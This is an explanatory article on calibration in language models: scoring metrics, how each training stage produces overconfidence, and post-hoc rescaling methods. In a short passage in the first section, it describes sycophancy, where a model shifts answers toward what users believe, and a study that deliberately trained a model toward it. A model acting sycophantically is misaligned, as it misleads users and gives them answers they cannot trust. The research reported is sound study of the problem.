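# Calibrating language models and fine-tuning them to correct errors and biases

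## What calibration is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. It can also give a confidence for an answer, meaning a probability, in one form or another, that the answer is correct. The model is *calibrated* when these probabilities match how often it is right: of a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally:

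$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Statisticians had studied calibration for decades before Guo and colleagues found that newer systems can be less well calibrated than older ones. A five-layer image classifier of an older design was well calibrated, while a 110-layer one was more accurate but much too confident.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but because its confidence never varies, nobody could use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. How well confidence separates the two is called *discrimination*.

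Developers try to train models not only to match their confidence to their accuracy but also to avoid systematic errors, which recur across attempts instead of varying like careless slips. For example, a model may repeat the same false claim however the user phrases the question. It may also shift its answers towards what the user appears to believe or want, a bias that researchers call *sycophancy*.

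Correcting a model's confidence does not necessarily correct its answers, or the reverse. If a model always names the wrong drug for some condition with 95% confidence, lowering the confidence to 5% brings it close to the model's actual accuracy of zero, but the model still names the wrong drug. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence went from barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones to exactly at chance.

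Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to train a bias into an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's calibration error on 1,000 ordinary exam questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which is well within noise. This is weak evidence that sycophancy and miscalibration are independent, because the training may not have made the model sycophantic. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts.

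### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can change its answers, its confidence or both.

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At each step, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers then adapt the resulting base model to particular uses, as described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

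*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training the model on examples of the desired output, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to imitate them. The method is the same as in pretraining, but it uses far less text, which is selected much more carefully.

*Preference training* uses judgements instead of examples. People, or a second model trained on their comparisons, compare responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses that rate higher. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

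In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model answers a problem, usually after writing out its reasoning, and an automatic checker compares the final answer with the known solution. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake, this is one way that training produces overconfidence.

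### Where a confidence number comes from

The confidence in all these definitions commonly comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, a number the model outputs as its confidence, or the agreement among repeated answers.

**Token probabilities** are the most direct. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher reads the model's probabilities for the letters A to D at the point where the answer goes and rescales them to sum to one. For a longer answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the usual choice is the geometric mean, so that length alone does not drag the number down:

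$$c_{\text{token}} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \right)^{1/m}$$

This costs almost nothing, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, but it requires access to them, and companies often withhold it.

Token probability also reflects how likely a particular string of words is, more than how likely the claim is to be true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five open models on four datasets and changed only the text in front of them. Token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 57% of the time after a bare question, and 76% of the time after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models' stated confidence did so 70% of the time in both cases, so which measure looked better depended on the prompt. A model that reasons before answering has already settled on its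 answer by the time it writes it, and Damani and colleagues found that the answer's tokens then have inflated probabilities.

**Verbalised confidence** is the confidence a model states when asked, such as "80%". It takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, open or closed, but the numbers are crude. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

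A model's stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small models in several formats. Ratings from 0 to 100 barely correlated with choices among five labels running from "certain" to "no idea" (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). In another format, the models gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and could pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model acting on 90% confidence would never pass. The models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

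Hedges such as "probably" are also a form of verbalised confidence, though a vaguer one. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages what probability a hedged answer conveyed. The typical reply was a range more than twenty percentage points wide.

**Output consistency** is how strongly a model's answers to one question concentrate on a single answer. To measure it, the researcher asks the same question $n$ times with some randomness and counts the number of times, $f$, that the most frequent answer appears. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the confidence as $f/n$. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one answer. Free text needs an extra step because two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning.

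The larger problem is that agreement measures only how often a model repeats an answer. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight samples out of ten and so gets a confidence of 0.8. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) group sampled answers by meaning to detect errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may name the correct protein variant in one sample and a different variant in the next. They note that sampling does not expose errors a model has learned from bad data, because those errors do not vary in this way. Output consistency therefore cannot detect the systematic errors described above.

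On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best-calibrated source of confidence estimates, followed by repeated sampling, hedges, and stated numbers. Multiple choice is the most favorable setting for token probabilities because each option is a single letter. Which source is best calibrated also depends on the score used.

### Expected calibration error

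The most common score is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$, find the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and take the gap between them. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

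Zero is perfect. A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with accuracy against confidence, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, which is arbitrary. Suppose that ten answers have a confidence of 0.72 and nine of them are right, while another ten have a confidence of 0.78 and six are right. Ten equal-width bins put all twenty answers in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Twenty equal-width bins separate the two groups, and the ECE becomes 0.18. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin, so binning underestimates the calibration error of methods that produce a continuous range of confidences, as Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) showed in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*.

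Very narrow bins cause the opposite error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and each bin holds one answer, the gap is 0.2 when the answer is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The average gap is then 0.32, even though the true calibration error is zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a squared version of ECE, that the statistical bias becomes negligible when there are few bins relative to the number of answers.

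Verbalised confidence makes this worse because the stated values cluster on a few round numbers, so slightly moving a bin's edge shifts a large share of them into another bin. For GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it was 0.051. The answers and stated confidences were the same in every case, so a claim that a method halved the ECE means little unless the binning stayed fixed.

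### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. To see why, take an answer whose true chance of being right is $p$ and state a confidence of $q$. The expected score is

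$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so only moving $q$ closer to $p$ lowers the total. Stating a probability that is too high or too low raises it. The *log score*, $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Pretraining minimises a log score over tokens. Developers can also use a proper scoring rule as a reward to train a model to state honest probabilities.

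ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a trick it calls "absurd", in which replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy reduces the ECE to zero but removes all the information about individual answers.

A useful identity, which Ghosh and colleagues take from weather forecasting, shows why the Brier score resists this trick. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let group $k$ hold $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

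$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a (1 - \bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when confidence levels separate answers into groups with different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

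### AUROC

Discrimination has its own score, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUROC. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a plain meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, counting half:

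$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and one no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged, even if they end up far from the model's actual accuracy.

### A worked example

For example, a model might answer twenty questions, giving ten of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other ten a confidence of 0.75. Eight of the first ten answers are correct, and four of the second ten are.

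The gaps are 0.15 in the first group and 0.35 in the second, so the ECE is 0.25. For the Brier score, the first group contributes $8 \times 0.05^2 + 2 \times 0.95^2 = 1.825$ and the second $4 \times 0.25^2 + 6 \times 0.75^2 = 3.625$, and the sum divided by twenty is 0.27. For AUROC, twelve right answers and eight wrong ones make 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 pairs, and the two tie in 40. Counting each tie as half gives $(48 + 20)/96 = 0.71$.

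Two possible corrections change the stated numbers but not the answers. The first replaces every number with 0.6, the overall accuracy. The second replaces 0.95 with 0.8 and 0.75 with 0.4, the true accuracy of each group.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.75 (original) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

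Both corrections reduce ECE to zero, but only the 0.8-and-0.4 version would help someone decide which answers to check. Assigning 0.6 to every answer still improves the Brier score, because it removes the 0.07 of reliability error caused by the original overconfidence and loses only 0.04 of resolution. A low ECE is therefore not very informative on its own, and an improved Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing whether reliability or resolution changed.

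The same thing happens with real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbalised confidence with agreement among ten samples on the same 842 questions. Verbalised confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Verbalised confidence looked well calibrated largely because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. The models were right on only 28% of the questions, and their verbalised confidence, after recalibration, rarely rose above 0.50.

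The model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLVR was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same scores by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

That last case is a problem for any study in which training changes the answers as well as the confidence. If a model states the same confidence $q$ for everything and its accuracy $a$ is lower than $q$, its ECE is $q - a$. If its accuracy then rises toward $q$, its ECE falls, even though the way it assigns confidence hasn't changed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found that pairs of real models with a larger gap in accuracy also had a larger apparent gap in calibration (a correlation of −0.67). When they compared two models only on questions that both got right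 or both got wrong, their calibration ranking often reversed.

Whether this makes the raw score unfair depends on how the score is used. Someone who will act on a model's stated 90% confidence needs the raw ECE, because they need to know how often answers given with that confidence are correct. A researcher who wants to know whether training taught the model anything about its own errors needs the controlled comparison.

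*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the verbalised confidence of fifteen commercial models on 200 private four-option questions. Newer models have since overtaken them. Five of the fifteen had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The study also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the difference was very small. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which answered 82.7% of questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.103.

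The human volunteer answered only 70.5% of questions correctly but still scored 0.105. By the identity above, the uncertainty term was 0.21 for the volunteer and 0.14 for Gemini, so the volunteer's confidence removed about 0.10 of it and Gemini's about 0.04. One person is a small sample, but respondents with nearly equal Brier scores can evidently differ greatly in how well they recognize their own errors.

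Developers seldom publish these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed recent technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration scores. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who usually have to rely on verbalised confidence or repeated sampling when they study closed models.

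## How training makes models overconfident

Base models are often fairly well calibrated after pretraining, and most overconfidence comes from later training. Researchers disagree about which stage causes it and why, partly because their experiments start from different models and measure confidence differently.

### Pretraining

Pretraining minimises the log score, a proper scoring rule, so a model lowers its loss by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs in real text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this leads to calibration. If the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold make up 70% of what it generates but only 60% of real text, then scaling their probabilities down by a common factor and renormalising would lower the loss. A large model can learn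 something close to that rescaling, so training should make the two shares roughly equal.

A calibrated model can still produce *hallucinations*, meaning plausible falsehoods presented as fact. Suppose a base model has learned that a date follows "was born on" but has never seen a particular person's birthday. If it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, because each date is right one time in 365. But when it generates text, it writes one of those dates, which is almost always wrong.

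Kalai and colleagues generalise this by linking generation to classification. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid ($V$) and some containing errors ($E$), and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Now set up a test in which half the examples are real text and half are errors picked uniformly from $E$, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is how often this classifier is wrong, the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

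$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to remove this miscalibration. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more possible wrong outputs than right ones.

To see why this holds, suppose the classifier accepts a text containing an error. The model must then generate that text with a probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice its probability of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test. Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts, so that part of real text lies below the threshold. A calibrated model has about the same share of its own output below the threshold. At most $|V|$ valid texts are in that share, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output and the rest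 of the share must be errors.

A model can therefore generate correct spelling, because spelling follows patterns that separate valid from invalid text. Birthdays follow no pattern, and for these Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and let $|E_c|$ be the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

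$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The bound builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. The share of facts that appear once thus indicates how many facts the model has never seen and can only guess. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 364 wrong dates per person and a hundred million training examples, the bound's two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so the floor for a calibrated model is 18%.

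The theorem assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, and it gives only a minimum. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such details less reliably than a database does.

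A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its $\delta$ would be large. Kalai and colleagues accept the implication that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. However, $\delta$ compares the text a model generates with its training text, not its confidence with its accuracy. A model that declined to guess unknown birthdays would have a higher $\delta$, but it could still be right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The theorem explains why base models generate false facts, but it doesn't imply that a more truthful model has to be overconfident.

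### Preference training

In 2023, OpenAI published plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this kind of change to *preference collapse*, in which a model comes to favour the preferred response far more strongly than people do.

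The standard training objective shows how this can happen. It maximises the reward for a response, minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual assumption is that the difference in reward between responses A and B equals the log odds that a person prefers A. If $P$ is the share of people who prefer A, the best possible model then satisfies

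$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left( \frac{P}{1-P} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the starting model produces A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would choose A 60% of the time, matching people. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds of A over B would be $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model would choose A 98% of the time.

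The formula concerns pairs of responses that people have compared, but Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse extends to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. One was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and three with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which has the same objective but doesn't train a separate reward model. On questions from three exam sets, the ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.20.

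These four models don't show how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues picked them for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's own release of Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was decent.

They also fine-tuned the four models on 3,000 exam questions with the correct answers. On new questions from the same sets, the ECE fell to between 0.02 and 0.07, and accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. The overconfidence is evidently reversible, at least on similar questions. But this is weak evidence that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, since training on correct answers with a log score should reduce it whatever its source.

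*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. It trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same data with SFT and with DPO. The preferred responses in DPO were the correct answers from SFT, and on classification tasks the rejected ones were randomly chosen wrong options. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. No person judged these responses, so a human taste for confident-sounding answers can't explain the difference. Human judgements may well add to the problem in ordinary preference training, but the objective alone seems enough to cause it.

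Some of the overconfidence that researchers find after preference training may have developed earlier. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the open Tülu 3 models through their training stages, keeping the length of answers about the same. Confident errors rose from 0.28% to 1.16% at the SFT stage, before any preference training. One of the four models that Xiao and colleagues tested was a Tülu model, so measuring its overconfidence only after DPO would attribute to DPO an increase that had partly happened during SFT.

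### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, most of which use the same scoring. On SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive to guess extends well beyond RLVR. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer.

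A 0/1 reward also pushes up the probability of the answers that a model does give. Imagine a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The expected reward rises linearly with $q$, the probability that the model answers A, so it is highest at $q = 1$. A model that maximizes this reward always answers A, and its token probability indicates 100% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. SFT on the correct answers would instead use a log score, which is highest on average at $q = 0.6$.

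The results in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) fit this prediction. During RLVR on mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a 2024 competition exam rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The exam has only thirty problems, which the model attempted eight times each, but the shift is large. After RLVR, the model's confidence hardly varied, so it gave little basis for telling good answers from bad ones.

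Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with SFT on three Qwen3 models. They trained on 500 commonsense questions from CommonsenseQA or, separately, on 500 examples of deciding whether a prompt was safe. They then tested each model on new examples from the same source and on a related dataset absent from training. Confidence was the probability of the final answer token. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were typical:

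| Test set | Start: accuracy, ECE | SFT: accuracy, ECE | RLVR: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 88.4%, 0.107 | 89.8%, 0.048 | 92.8%, 0.067 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.1%, 0.243 | 87.5%, 0.053 | 89.0%, 0.110 |
| XSTest (not in training) | 80.9%, 0.182 | 86.2%, 0.083 | 87.8%, 0.122 |

RLVR's apparent improvement in calibration here comes almost entirely from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On CommonsenseQA, average confidence calculated this way was about 98% before RLVR and 99% after. SFT lowered it to about 88%.

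To find out why RLVR left confidence so high, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, gave the final answer a probability above 0.99. They concluded that RLVR couldn't improve calibration because there were no well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that ended in a different answer. The model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, again giving it a probability close to 1. The final token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, which would explain the inflated probabilities that Damani and colleagues also found.

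The RLVR models in the table reasoned before answering, while the SFT models learned to give the answer directly. If reasoning by itself pushes the final token's probability towards 1, some of the gap between SFT and RLVR may come from the reasoning rather than the reward. Separating the two effects would require training both kinds of model with reasoning or both without it.

A lack of well-calibrated responses can't fully explain the overconfidence either. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, the model started with lower and more varied confidence, and RLVR still raised that confidence. A 0/1 reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so even if the model produced a response with a well-calibrated probability, it would get no extra reward for it. Researchers have since tried to fix RLVR by making the reward depend on confidence too.

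### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT looks good in these comparisons, but in other experiments it made models overconfident. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on general instructions and responses, the usual way to turn a base model into an assistant. They tested the models on exam questions translated into many languages, including some unlikely to appear in the fine-tuning data.

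On GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, fine-tuning raised the ECE of every model. The worst case was Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, whose ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317 with one instruction dataset while its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.071 and accuracy barely changed. The increase in confidence also extended beyond the languages in the fine-tuning data, since models became more confident but no more accurate on Yoruba, which the data didn't include.

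An exception was a harder test in 29 languages, where Mistral-7B's ECE fell slightly, from 0.150 to between 0.129 and 0.132, as its accuracy improved.

Huang and colleagues prevented most of the damage to calibration with *label smoothing*. Ordinary SFT trains a model to give the correct token a probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target to around 90%, for example, and spreads the remainder evenly over the vocabulary. It reduced Gemma2-2B's ECE on GlobalMMLU from 0.317 to 0.044 with almost no change in accuracy, so the extra confidence evidently came from the training target. It also worked across languages, even though the smoothed data contained few of them.

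The models' calibration before SFT probably explains part of the disagreement about its effect. Yaldiz and colleagues used models that were already close to 100% confident, so SFT could hardly make their calibration worse. Huang and colleagues started from base models that were mostly well calibrated on GlobalMMLU. The training data also differed. Yaldiz and colleagues trained directly on the answer token whose probability they later measured, using questions much like those in the test, which training on general instruction data doesn't do.

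Repeating training data may also make models overconfident. A log score favours accurate probabilities on the training data, most of which is new to the model during pretraining. Fine-tuning often goes over a small dataset several times, so a model can approach 100% probability on the training answers without getting equally good at new questions. Xiao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their models harder, on the text of the questions as well as the answers. Without an added calibration term, the models reached about 90% accuracy but were poorly calibrated.

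Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that the effect depends on what the model already knows. They sampled several answers to each training question from Llama3-8B and sorted the questions into known and unknown based on whether the answers were correct. They then fine-tuned the model on six datasets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, both on similar questions and on two other test sets. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to worsen calibration.

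When a model was trained on known data, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. With unknown data, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the model trained on unknown data had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the one trained on known data, whose confidence averaged above 85% even when it was wrong.

The datasets were the same size and came from the same source, so the quantity of data can't explain this. Difficulty might, because questions that a model already answers correctly are probably also easier. Deleting known data doesn't reliably help, since removing a quarter of it improved calibration on one science dataset and worsened it on another.

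Wang and colleagues therefore kept all the data but restrained the model's confidence, for instance through label smoothing, only on examples it currently seemed to know. Their method, CogCalib, lowered the ECE on one set of science questions from 0.112 to 0.025 and left accuracy about the same. Accuracy fell when they restrained confidence on every example, or on a random set the same size as the set of known examples. The distinction between known and unknown data therefore seems useful, whether or not prior knowledge is the underlying cause.

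### Later fine-tuning on new material

Companies often fine-tune a finished model to add specialised knowledge, which can undo its existing calibration. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of unrelated questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Standard SFT raised accuracy on the invented authors from 53.5% to 83.5%, but worsened the Brier score on TruthfulQA by 0.147.

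Their alternative, FINCH, changes the size of the training steps. They prove an upper bound on the damage a step can do to old abilities, which grows with the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. FINCH therefore makes the learning rate inversely proportional to that square root, so the model takes smaller steps on material that it predicts badly. The model trained with FINCH learned the invented facts equally well (83.3%), and its Brier score worsened by 9.1 points instead of 14.7.

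Every fact about the authors was new to the model, but Prashant and colleagues' result and the finding that unknown data is good for calibration could both be right. Wang and colleagues showed only that unknown data did less harm than known data, while Prashant and colleagues compared the model before and after training and had no group trained on known facts. One team also measured token probabilities and the other verbalised confidence. Researchers could test the difference directly by training one copy of a model on known facts and another on new ones, then comparing both kinds of confidence on unrelated questions.

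Much of the 14.7-point increase in Brier score may come from lower accuracy rather than a change in confidence. SFT also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.9 points. If a model always stated 100% confidence, its Brier score would equal its error rate, so the loss of accuracy alone could raise the score by as much as 13.9 points. With FINCH, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points while the Brier score worsened by 9.1, so most of that increase probably comes from less accurate confidence.

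FINCH seems to preserve a model's general abilities better than its calibration. Across six combinations of model and task, it reduced the average loss on general benchmarks by 93% compared with standard SFT. Its advantage in calibration was much smaller and depended on the training task. After training on Galician, the Brier score worsened by 3.3 points with FINCH and 6.2 with SFT, but after training on chemistry questions, it worsened by 2.6 points with FINCH and 1.4 with SFT. In the experiment with invented authors, one method limited the increase in Brier score to 1.9 points by ignoring the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, but the model learned almost nothing about the authors, with an accuracy of 53.8%.

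## Rescaling confidence after training

Developers can correct a model's confidence without changing its answers. They usually run the trained model on questions with known answers, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and fit a formula that maps confidence to accuracy. These questions should be *held out*, or not used in training, because models tend to be unusually accurate and confident on their training data.

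### Temperature scaling

To choose among options, a model first computes a raw score for each one, its *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, and takes the highest resulting probability as the confidence:

$$c = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. Developers use the same formula to make generated text more or less random, but here the temperature affects only the confidence number.

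To fit $T$, a developer runs the model on the held-out questions, saves the logits, and searches for the temperature that minimises the average log score of the correct options. The model doesn't change. The search takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is a single number.

With two options, only the gap $g$ between the two logits matters, and the formula becomes

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

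When the logits of two options differ by 3, the model's confidence in the higher one is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1.5, which lowers the confidence to 82%. The same option still has the higher logit, so the model's choice doesn't change. If 82% of the held-out answers with a gap of 3 are right, a temperature of about 2 fits them best.

On a 110-layer image classifier, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 with a single temperature. They also tried a more flexible formula that mixed all 100 logits. They fitted its parameters, about 10,000 of them, to only 5,000 held-out images, and the ECE rose to 0.255.

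Language models can need much larger corrections. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures to general-purpose models judging whether content was harmful. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. At a temperature of 9, a logit gap of 3 gives 58% confidence instead of 95%.

### Platt scaling and histogram binning

Temperature scaling needs logits, but Platt scaling works with any numerical score $z$ for an answer:

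$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

For each held-out answer, the developer records the score and whether the answer was right, then picks the $a$ and $b$ that minimise the log score. This is ordinary logistic regression. For a stated confidence $p$, a natural choice of score is the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 90% becomes 2.2. The log odds of 100% are infinite, so the developer has to cap the stated confidence, for instance at 99%.

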